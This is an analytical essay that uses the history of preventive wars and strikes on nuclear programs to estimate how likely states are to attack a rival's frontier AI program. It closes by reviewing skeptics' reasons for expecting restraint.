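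Selection bias is probably the most serious of these problems. Historians pay more attention to power shifts that ended in war, so a list drawn from their books is likely to miss some that ended peacefully, and adding those would lower the 75% figure. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes continuing work to measure national power and how leaders perceived changes in it, which could eventually help. Hanania notes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison acknowledges his cases might not withstand statistical scrutiny.

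### Germany in 1914

On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany gave Austria-Hungary a "blank check", a promise to support whatever it decided to do about Serbia. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month after the killing, and Russia mobilized its army in response. Germany then declared war on Russia and its ally France and invaded Belgium, which brought Britain into the war.

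The case for calling this a preventive war depends on what German leaders expected from Russia. In 1913 Russia announced a "grand program" to enlarge its army, which observers thought would outnumber Germany's by three to one in 1917. Germany planned to defeat France before turning east, assuming Russia would need six weeks to mobilize, but French investment in Russian railways was reducing that time to two weeks. Levy notes that German military leaders expected to be able to beat Russia on its own for years to come. But they feared that by 1917 they might be unable to beat Russia and France together.

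In 1914, German leaders thought their chance of winning (p in the previous section's inequality) was still good and that their share of any later settlement (v) would be poor. Many of them openly favored fighting soon. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor at the time, later admitted in private that the war had been preventive in a certain sense.

Scholars disagree about whether German leaders wanted a general war or only accepted the risk of one. Copeland argues that they deliberately brought it about. Levy takes a similar view, citing the German historian Fritz Fischer, and adds that German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilize first so that Russia would get the blame. Fearon instead thinks they initially hoped Russia would back down.

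The blank check is consistent with either reading. The Belfer Center attributes it both to fear of Russia and to fear that Austria-Hungary, Germany's only ally, would collapse if it did not crush its enemies in the Balkans. The German government could have made the same promise whether it wanted a wider war or mainly wanted to save its ally and was willing to risk one.

Russia's behavior is also hard to explain. If its relative power was growing, it should have avoided a confrontation until its army was ready. Levy suggests that one side may have misjudged the balance of power, that the two sides may have looked at different kinds of power, or that domestic politics may have mattered more. *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (Levy and Mulligan, 2017) returns to the question. The political scientist Jack Snyder has argued that several of the powers came to see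 1914 as a better year to fight than any later one. He and Levy debated this claim in 2015.

Fear of Russia also does little to explain why the crisis began. Kim and Morrow observe in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) that the largest wars have tended to start as small ones that major powers then joined. The First World War began as an Austrian war on Serbia. German fears had been growing for several years by then, so a statistical study of 1912 or 1913 would have recorded a motive but no war. A country behind in AI might similarly tolerate its rival's lead until a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, made war seem likely anyway.

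The First World War counts as preventive if fear of decline only has to be one important motive. It doesn't count if the ruling power has to attack the rising one, because Allison treats Britain as the ruling power, and Britain entered the war after Germany had already attacked. Levy's strictest test excludes this war and every other.

### Britain and France in the 1930s

Germany built 368 military aircraft in 1933, the year Hitler took power, and 5,235 in 1938, when it produced more than Britain and France combined. At the start of that period, those two countries together spent twice as much on defense as Germany, but by 1937 Germany spent twice as much as they did. The German army grew from 39 divisions in 1936 to 103 in 1939.

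Among historians, the most discussed opportunity for preventive war came in March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a region bordering France that Germany had agreed to keep demilitarized. Britain and France did not respond with force. In 1938 they accepted Germany's annexation of the Sudetenland, part of Czechoslovakia, and they declared war only when Germany invaded Poland in September 1939.

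The Belfer Center blames a failure to recognize the danger, saying that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister from 1937, believed Hitler merely wanted to correct the wrongs of the 1919 peace treaty. Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time* that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected to have to fight eventually. But those leaders believed that the military balance had already shifted in Germany's favor by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade, so they expected to be in a better position to fight later than in 1936.

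If Ripsman and Levy are right, the theory that predicts preventive attacks in other cases also explains Britain's restraint, because a state that is unlikely to win now and expects to recover later has two reasons to wait. Levy calls the belief that Germany's advantage would be temporary the critical factor in British policy. That belief proved too optimistic, at least for Britain's ally France, which Germany occupied within a year of the declaration of war.

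Political concerns may also have mattered. Levy discusses Scott Silverstone's argument that British leaders rejected force in 1936 partly because they thought even a successful attack would leave an unstable and illegitimate order in Europe. Silverstone adds that British and French leaders feared a preventive war would divide their own publics. Levy considers the argument important but says it needs further testing.

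Democracy may have mattered more generally. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Schweller claims that no democracy has started a preventive war, whereas declining authoritarian powers have preferred to. Levy thinks "never" is too strong but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained. Elected leaders face the political consequences of starting a war now, but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. If this is right, British and French restraint is a doubtful guide to how the Chinese government would behave if it were behind in AI.

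Allison counts this rivalry as one of his 12 wars, but it is better evidence of restraint toward a rising rival, because the declining powers let six years pass without attacking. However, the British accepted a decline they expected to reverse, so their example is most relevant to a laggard that thinks it can catch up and much less relevant to one that expects to stay behind for good.

### The rate under different denominators

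The 16 rivalries can stand in for episodes of rapid power shift, although Allison chose them without formally measuring how fast power shifted. Years of possible conflict can be counted using the Correlates of War project, an academic database on armed conflict. It classified between four and eight states as major powers at almost every point from 1816 to 2016. Counting each pair of major powers once per year gives about 3,000 pair-years. Five of the six wars marked "yes" in the earlier table fall within that period.

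| What is counted | Count | Rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars of any kind, per rivalry | 12 of 16 | 75% | Published by the Belfer Center |
| Wars the ruling power fought partly to check the rising one, per rivalry | 3 of 16 | 19% | Calculated from the case summaries |
| Wars begun partly from fear of decline, per rivalry | 6 of 16 | 38% | Calculated from the case summaries and Levy's article |
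| The same, including arguable cases | 9 of 16 | 56% | Calculated in the same way |
| Wars begun partly from fear of decline, per war | 6 of 12 | 50% | Calculated in the same way |
| Wars begun partly from fear of decline, per pair-year, 1816–2016 | 5 in about 3,000 | 0.17% | Calculated using the list of major powers |

Disputes about particular wars affect the yearly rate least. Adding Hitler's war would raise it only to 0.2%, while moving one war into or out of the set of 16 changes the rate per rivalry by about six percentage points.

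Duration explains only part of the gap between 0.17% and 38%. Over a 30-year rivalry, a yearly risk of 0.17% compounds to about 5%. Much of the rest arises because most pair-years involve no serious power shift, or no rivalry at all. Britain and France, allies since 1945, contribute 71 pair-years. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts in power as "exceedingly rare". A laggard watching a rival approach superintelligence would be facing one of these rare shifts, so 0.17% is almost certainly too low a starting point. But 38% may be too high, because of the selection bias in Allison's list. A better figure would require a list of power shifts compiled without regard to how they ended.

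All five wars since 1816 began before any state had nuclear weapons. They occurred over roughly 2,050 pair-years, a rate of about 0.24% per pair-year, and there have been none in the roughly 965 pair-years after 1945. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of no such war after 1945 would have been about 9%. That is reasonable evidence that the risk has fallen, though it can't separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of alliances among the major powers. The peaceful period includes the years when the United States had a nuclear monopoly and chose not to attack the Soviet Union.

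Some power shifts may also be missing because states were afraid to attempt them, as Debs and Monteiro argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*. In their model, a state that openly invests in a large and rapid increase in its military power can expect a preventive war, so it does not invest and peace continues. Wars happen when the investment might go undetected, and a state that fears a rival is arming sometimes attacks one that is not. If the model is right, a low rate of preventive war partly reflects successful deterrence of the kind MAIM predicts, and counting wars cannot distinguish this from unwillingness to attack.

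### Why the wars are rare and the motive is common

Fear of decline can precede most major wars and still seldom lead to one, because it is also common in peacetime. Suppose that 10 wars broke out in 3,000 pair-years, and that one side feared decline before 6 of them, or 60%. The effect of that fear on the risk of war would depend on how often it was present overall, as the following invented figures show.

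| Pair-years with fear of decline | Yearly risk of war with the fear | Yearly risk of war without it |
|---|---|---|
| 900 of 3,000 | 0.67% (6 in 900) | 0.19% (4 in 2,100) |
| 1,800 of 3,000 | 0.33% (6 in 1,800) | 0.33% (4 in 1,200) |

In the first row, fear of decline more than triples the risk of war, which is the kind of result Bell and Johnson report. In the second row, it makes no difference to the risk, as Lemke found. In both rows, historians would find this motive in 6 of the 10 wars, and a state that feared decline would stay at peace in more than 99 years out of 100.

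So a forecaster needs to know what distinguishes the few frightened states that attacked from the many that did not. Levy expects the incentive to attack to be stronger when the shift in power is large, fast and apparently permanent, and when the declining state has no other way to protect itself. These conditions resemble what some analysts expect from superintelligence. But he also expects a stronger incentive when the state is likely to win a war now without heavy losses, so weaker states rarely attack stronger rivals whose advantage is growing. An AI laggard would usually be the weaker side.

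Levy treats Japan in 1941 as an important exception. Japan depended on imported raw materials, and the United States had cut off much of its supply in response to Japanese expansion in China and elsewhere in Asia. Copeland argues that restrictive trade policies dating from the Depression had already led Japanese leaders to expect economic and military decline. They knew they could not keep up with American industry but judged a desperate war less bad than the alternatives. Levy points to psychological research suggesting that people take greater risks when facing losses.

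Japan's attack shows that a state that is behind may fight a much stronger one if it sees only bad options, but this is a single case, and Japan did not face a nuclear-armed opponent. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think the probability of a preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms, and that such a war is more likely to start because a state wants to preserve its monopoly than because a state wants to prevent a rival from gaining one.

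## How often have states attacked rivals' nuclear programs?

An attack on a rival's AI program would resemble the bombing of a reactor more than the outbreak of the First World War. States have openly attacked nuclear programs more than a dozen times since 1941, mostly during wars already under way. Great powers have considered attacking one another's nuclear programs in at least three rivalries but have never done so.

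Nuclear programs are a useful comparison because rivals may expect them, like frontier AI, to change the balance of power within a few years. They also depend on large facilities that an attacker can sometimes find and destroy. The counts here cover only open attacks, so they exclude Stuxnet and the killing of nuclear scientists.

### What Fuhrmann and Kreps counted

After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps set out to list every attack of this kind. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) covers 1941 to 2000. They count an attack when a state uses force against facilities linked to a nuclear weapons program in order to delay the bomb. They also record cases in which a state seriously considered an attack but decided against it. Their data include only targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

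In related work, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined 16 attacks on nuclear programs between 1942 and 2007. According to their paper *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), only Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 took place in peacetime.

The total depends on whether repeated raids on one target are counted separately, since Allied forces attacked the same Norwegian heavy-water plant several times. The table below therefore groups attacks by attacker and target. It draws mainly on Fuhrmann's survey in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* and extends it to late 2026.

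| Attacker | Target | Date | Setting | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, the United States and Norwegian saboteurs | Germany | 1942–44 | Second World War | Months of lost heavy-water production |
| Iran | Iraq | 1980 | Iran-Iraq War | Minor damage to a reactor |
| Israel | Iraq | 1981 | Peacetime | Reactor destroyed, secret program expanded |
| Iraq | Iran | 1984–88 | Iran-Iraq War | Damage to an unfinished power plant |
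| United States, with allies | Iraq | 1991, 1993, 1998 | Gulf War and its aftermath | Heavy damage, but some sites missed |
| Israel | Syria | 2007 | Peacetime | Reactor destroyed, no known replacement |
| Israel | Iran | 2025, 2026 | Began a war in 2025 and joined another in 2026 | Known enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged |
| United States | Iran | 2025, 2026 | Joined Israel's war, then began another alongside it | The same |

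Some of these attacks fit the definition poorly. Fuhrmann describes Iraq's raids on the Iranian power plant as part of a broader campaign against economic targets, and the 1993 American missile strike as punishment for Iraq's obstruction of inspections. A state already at war also takes on little extra risk by attacking a nuclear plant. The raids of 1981 and 2007 and the attacks on Iran since 2025 are more informative than the rest for a forecast about two states at peace.

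Fuhrmann's survey also contains seven pairs of states in which one seriously considered attacking the other's program and never did. The United States made plans to attack China's program in the early 1960s, and Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant, and Washington declined. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s, and Pakistan considered attacking Indian sites in 1984. South Korea considered a raid on North Korea in 1991, as did the United States in 1994.

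Some of these states came close to attacking. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Kahuta, but her government called it off at the last minute. William Perry, the American defense secretary in 1994, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been prepared to risk war with North Korea. A diplomatic agreement ended that crisis.

| What is counted | Attacked | Rate |
|---|---|---|
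| States that actively pursued nuclear weapons | 4 of about 20 | About 20% |
| Pairs in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking a program without nuclear weapons | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| The same, excluding pairs already at war over something else | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| Great-power rivalries in which one side considered an attack | 0 of 3 | 0% |

The 53% and 36% figures are probably too high. Governments keep discussions of possible attacks secret, so the list must miss some cases where leaders considered an attack and decided against it, while open attacks are hard to miss. The 20% figure avoids that problem but includes programs that no rival feared, such as Britain's.

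None of the four states attacked (Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria) has built a bomb, and no state that did build one suffered an open attack on its program beforehand. This could mean attacks work, but the four were also fairly easy to attack, since Germany was already at war with much of the world and the others were much weaker than Israel or the United States.

### When states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack another state's nuclear program, or consider doing so, if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. Other researchers later reran the original code on the same data and got the same coefficient for violent conflict (2.845, p = .005). This confirms the calculation but does not test whether the pattern holds in new cases.

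The United States and China fought each other in Korea in the 1950s and have divergent interests today, so two of these conditions apply to them. The condition about autocracy applies only if China is the target. Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy, which makes this record a better precedent for an American attack on a Chinese program than for the reverse. The record also limits how far Schweller's claim about democracies and preventive war applies to limited strikes, because two democracies, Israel and the United States, carried out all the attacks that did not begin during another war.

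Researchers disagree about whether the threat of retaliation prevents attacks. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that it did not. Ludvik (2019), in *Closing the Window of Vulnerability*, found no past strike in which the target had threatened conventional retaliation, and concluded that such a threat is enough to deter a strike. The attacks on Iran count against his conclusion. Iran had warned for years that it would retaliate if attacked, and in June 2025 it fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. However, Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defenses and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah in 2024, so Israeli leaders had less to fear. Neither study settles the question for AI, because a country behind in AI that attacked the United States or China would have to worry about nuclear retaliation, and Fuhrmann and Kreps left nuclear-armed targets out of their data.

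In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than media coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with Iran and Iran had spread its program over several sites. Their forecast held for 13 years, until Iran was attacked in June 2025. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024, so the direct conflict that Fuhrmann and Kreps had found missing was by then at least partly present. An analyst who used the historical record to estimate the likelihood of an attack on an AI program could similarly be right for a long time before circumstances changed.

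*Unfair fights* (Schub 2017) adds the initial balance of power as a factor. In standard bargaining models such as Powell's, the shift in power needed to cause war is the same whether the two states start out nearly equal or one is much stronger.

Schub thinks this is unrealistic because a war against a weak state costs less and has a more certain outcome. In a poster version of the study, Schub measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the rising state's chance of winning. This equals 0.25 in an even contest and 0.09 when the rising state has a 10% chance. If governments dislike risk, they will attack a weak state over a smaller shift in power than they would an equal.

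The poster tests this on 113 cases in which a state faced a rival with a nuclear program. Schub estimates a 16% probability of preventive conflict for a pair as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq after 1976, and a probability about 21 percentage points higher for a pair as unequal as the United States and Iraq after 1987. He considers this good news for the United States and China, because near-equals should fight only over large shifts in power. But a decisive strategic advantage would be an extremely large shift, so his result is less reassuring for AI than for ordinary economic growth.

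### The United States and the Soviet Union

Between August 1945 and August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, privately urged the United States to threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless Soviet forces withdrew from Berlin and eastern Germany.

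Two documentary histories, *A "Wasting Asset"* (Trachtenberg, 1988) and *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990), show that American officials took preventive war more seriously than the government's public statements suggested. But the United States had only about 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and had sent most of its wartime army home. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that the planned atomic offensive would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but did not expect it to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

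American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested a bomb the following month. Because the United States expected its nuclear monopoly to last several more years, it had little reason to start a war it might not win.

Calls for preventive war grew louder after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly proposed a war to compel cooperation for peace. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week. President Truman then said in a radio address that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Trachtenberg shows that the idea survived into the Eisenhower administration. In 1953 Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to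 future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. By early 1955 his administration had formally rejected preventive war.

Moral objections and military weakness both favored restraint before 1949, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. Truman never had the option of a preventive war that his generals expected to win without heavy losses. He also lacked a good option for a limited strike, because American intelligence knew little about where the Soviet nuclear facilities were.

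### The United States and China

American officials considered limited strikes on China's nuclear program. Fuhrmann notes that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and teams of Taiwanese saboteurs. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified records. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September Kennedy asked Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, whether aircraft could deliver several hundred commandos to Chinese nuclear sites.

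Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, developed the main case against an attack. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would change little, because China would still be far weaker than the United States and afraid of American retaliation. Bombers could miss sites that American intelligence had not found. Even a successful attack would delay China's program by only a few years, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or elsewhere in Asia.

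In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They also agreed to ask Moscow again about joint action, but the Soviet ambassador gave them no encouragement. China tested its first bomb on October 16. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used enriched uranium, so the planner's doubts about the intelligence were justified.

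The president's advisers made an exception for a war with China that started for some other reason. In that case, they expected to look closely at attacking its nuclear facilities.

The change of president may also have mattered. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark argues that Kennedy considered military options because he was deeply pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons, and that Johnson dropped them because he was more optimistic. A Carnegie Endowment review praises her archival evidence. If she is right, two leaders of the same country can respond differently to nearly the same power shift, so one leader's decision is a weak guide to what another would do.

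### The Soviet Union and China

By 1969 China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had a small nuclear arsenal. That March, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. On August 18, Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities.

Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, favored a massive nuclear attack that would end the Chinese threat for good. Other officers, he said, warned that China's size and population would draw the Soviet Union into an endless war. A smaller strike might have left China with enough weapons to hit a Soviet city. American leaders also made it known that they would not welcome an attack. In September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart at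 Beijing's airport, and border talks began in October.

Fuhrmann believes the Soviet Union seriously considered a strike on China's nuclear program, but some historians suspect that Soviet leaders mainly wanted to frighten China into negotiating. The evidence comes largely from American records and Shevchenko's memoir, because many Soviet files remain closed. If Moscow was bluffing, an attack was less likely than it seemed. The threats probably helped bring China to the talks, but China continued to build nuclear weapons.

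### What the strikes on Iraq and Syria achieved

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced three, four or five bombs. France stopped helping the Iraqi program after the raid.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the strike intensified Iraq's effort. She finds that before the strike, Iraq was drifting toward the ability to build a bomb but had no dedicated weapons program. International inspectors and French technicians would have made it difficult to take plutonium from Osirak unnoticed. After the strike, Saddam approved a secret program to enrich uranium, and the outside world did not learn its size until after the 1991 Gulf War. Khidhir Hamza, who had worked in the program,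 later claimed that its staff grew from about 400 to 7,000, though critics have questioned his reliability.

Iraq still had no bomb ten years after Israel's 1981 raid on its reactor. Its engineers had to master difficult enrichment methods without French help, so the raid may have delayed Iraq even as it strengthened Saddam's determination. The war with Iran, which began in 1980, also gave him a reason to want nuclear weapons regardless of the raid. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is strongest on the program's growth after 1981. It is harder to know whether Iraq would have had a bomb sooner if the reactor had survived.

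The strike on Syria's reactor was a clearer success. Syria was building the reactor with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be militarily easy but expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Israel destroyed the reactor on its own in September 2007, before it began operating. Syria bulldozed the remains and did not retaliate, and few governments condemned the raid. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018, and this silence made it easier for Syria's leaders to ignore the attack. No evidence has emerged of a replacement reactor, and the civil war that began in 2011 made one very unlikely.

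Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude from their 16 cases that the peacetime strikes caused modest delays and that the wartime raids achieved less. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated its program at one main site, which made Israel's task much easier. The peacetime strikes also came well before either country was close to a bomb. This suggests that an attacker who wants to delay an AI program would do better to act early, when the evidence of danger would be weakest and the attack hardest to justify to other governments.

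### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except an underground one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, but has not let the agency inspect it.

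Early American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months in a leaked intelligence assessment to as much as two years in a Pentagon statement in July 2025. In October 2026, IAEA director Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the bombed facilities since June 2025 (NDTV, *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, 2026). Those facilities had gone 16 months without visible rebuilding, so the shortest estimates look too low for them.

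The delay to an Iranian bomb is much less certain. The IAEA cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It also does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites on November 19, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The strikes destroyed plants that inspectors had been able to visit and left other governments knowing less about the material Iran still has.

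On February 28, 2026, after the strikes of 2025, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and nuclear facilities were among the targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The Times of Israel's *Iran hasn't attempted to repair nuclear facilities* (2026) notes that President Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as a major reason for the war, although he also insisted that the earlier strikes had "obliterated" the program. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had told Congress in writing that Iran was not trying to rebuild its enrichment capability.

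Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, gave other reasons for the war, including Iran's growing missile and drone forces and an expected Israeli attack that might have led Iran to retaliate against Americans. The 2026 war therefore counts as an attack on a nuclear program, but fear of the program may not have been its main cause. By late October Trump was again saying he might order more strikes. How soon the attackers returned is evidence against expecting a single strike to settle the matter, for Iran or for a frontier AI program.

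### Targets with nuclear weapons

Almost all of this experience comes from attacks on states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's survey includes only four cases in which the target could. Some prominent Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969. After the Osirak raid, Libya asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help it attack Dimona, but neither was interested. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but they missed. American officials reportedly also discussed a limited strike on North Korea in 2017 and 2018, after it had tested several bombs.

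Iraq and Libya resembled an AI laggard in one way: each wanted to attack a state that had weapons it lacked. But Libya could not attack alone, and an American-led coalition was already bombing Iraq heavily. Neither was a great power with a nuclear arsenal to lose.

Nuclear weapons do not protect a state from every conventional attack. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid drones in trucks near Russian air bases and launched them from inside Russia. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) gives this as an example of adversaries becoming more willing to strike nuclear powers with conventional weapons. A nuclear-armed state that leads in AI could not safely assume that its arsenal would protect its data centers. But Ukraine was already fighting a full-scale invasion, and a government at peace would have much more to lose by attacking.

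The Soviet debate over attacking China in 1969 is the closest match to the United States and China today. Both states had nuclear weapons and had recently fought each other, and the Soviet Union considered destroying particular Chinese facilities. It is still an imperfect match for a Chinese attack on an American program, because the Soviet Union was far stronger than China.

Three cases without an attack are also too few to establish a low rate. If the chance of an attack had been 20% in each case, there would have been a 51% chance of seeing none (0.8³). If it had been 63%, the chance of seeing none would have been about 5%. The sample can rule out that great powers nearly always attack in this position, but a rate of one in five remains possible.

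The reasons leaders gave are more informative than the number of attacks. In 1964, American officials doubted they could find every important Chinese nuclear site. They also thought a Chinese bomb would change so little that delaying it by a few years was not worth a wider conflict. A state that is behind in AI could have the same doubts about finding its targets. But if it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would value a few years' delay much more than the American officials did.

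## Why do skeptics expect restraint?

Skeptics agree that a state might badly want to delay a rival's AI program. But they doubt that the state's leaders would be sure enough of the danger to attack, or confident enough that an attack would work without starting a major war. Researchers at RAND have developed this view most fully. They rely more on the conditions that would have to hold before a state attacked now than on how rarely states have attacked in the past.

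### What leaders would have to believe

In their 2025 study, Burdette and Demelash ask what would follow politically if progress toward AGI continued quickly. States might go to war to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, assesses that danger using four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes:

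- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the available kinds of preventive attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including both war and the excessive demands a stronger rival might make in peacetime

These variables closely fit the bargaining model of preventive war. The last one matters because a laggard that expects its rival to leave it alone has a high v, even if the rival becomes much stronger.

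The study finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark notes that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

In the most dangerous case, leaders believe four things at once: that AGI will shift the balance of power decisively and permanently, that the shift will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them, that force can prevent it, and that using force will not start a general war that ruins them anyway.

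War can be unlikely even if each belief is fairly likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that leaders hold the first belief, and a 60% chance that they hold each later belief if they hold the ones before it. The chance that they hold all four is then 13% (0.6⁴). If the chance at each step is 80%, the total is 41%, about the same as Delaney's 42% for an effective Chinese attack. The 60% and 80% figures are only illustrative, but two analysts could have fairly similar views about each step and still reach very different forecasts.

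### War in one version, attacks in the next

Burdette and Demelash concluded from three scenarios that states are more likely to fight to keep an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. This comparison is about "preventive war" in the working paper and "preventive attacks" in the later version, but both versions describe only the probability of war as low.

So the later abstract leaves open how likely attacks short of war are, and someone who expects a laggard to sabotage the leader's program can accept everything in it. The change was probably deliberate, because the abstract also replaces "preventive war risks" with "pressures for preventive military action". Even that phrase may not cover a covert cyberattack, which many people would not call military action.

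Judging by the study's variables, a state that already has AGI might be more likely to attack than one that fears falling behind. The leader would know that AGI was real and roughly what it could do, rather than acting on a forecast as the laggard would. It could also use its AI to make an attack more effective and to defend itself against retaliation.

The nuclear record partly supports this finding. In the peacetime raids of 1981 and 2007 and the attacks on Iran since 2025, states with nuclear weapons tried to stop a weaker state from getting them. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to preserve its nuclear monopoly, and it doubted that it could win quickly. A state leading in AI might have the same doubt.

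If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader is more likely to attack than a laggard is, and a forecast that covers only attacks by laggards leaves this out. The United States, for example, might reach AGI first and then attack Chinese data centers to stay ahead. That would be a preventive attack over AI, but it would not confirm the prediction that laggards will stop the leader.

### A motive is not enough

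Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that for the AI race to cause more conflict between states, it would have to give leaders a motive to use force, such as insecurity or a belief in their own invincibility. Deterrence would also have to fail, meaning that leaders decided force was a good idea despite its likely consequences. Mueller thinks discussions of AI and stability often focus on the motive and neglect the decision to act.

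He also thinks China may not have the motive. Its leaders might let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to put it to better use. In that case they would want the American programs to keep running. China's leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

A country that is behind in AI can copy the leader's models instead of attacking its program, but only while copying remains possible. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, judge that China could very likely steal a current American model and so stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. Better protection for model weights would remove that option, which could make sabotage more attractive to a laggard that had been relying on theft.

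Mueller describes three ways to deter an attack. The target can make an attack likely to fail by hardening, hiding or duplicating facilities. It can also threaten retaliation, or make restraint more rewarding, for instance by sharing technology. He thinks threats of retaliation are hard to make credible against limited or deniable attacks, so deterrence is more likely to fail against sabotage than against a missile strike.

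Mueller's analysis depends partly on timing. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that major economies and militaries will need more than a few years to adopt it widely once it arrives. That would give a lagging state time to respond without starting a preventive war. If the transition were much faster, waiting would be riskier and his reasons for expecting restraint would be weaker.

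### Whether the old causes of restraint will last

According to RAND's summary, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), by Mueller, Burdette and two colleagues, argues that the forces that restrained states in the past are still in place. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight reduce the risk further.

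This is a claim about what causes restraint. The rarity of preventive war supports it only indirectly, by suggesting that these causes have prevented war before. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether each cause would still restrain a state that expected to fall permanently behind.

Nuclear deterrence is the skeptics' strongest reason to expect restraint. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. If he is right, attacking remains dangerous, and a laggard has less need to attack because its own arsenal will still protect it. But if its leaders thought the arsenal would soon be useless, they might want to attack while it still gave them some protection against retaliation.

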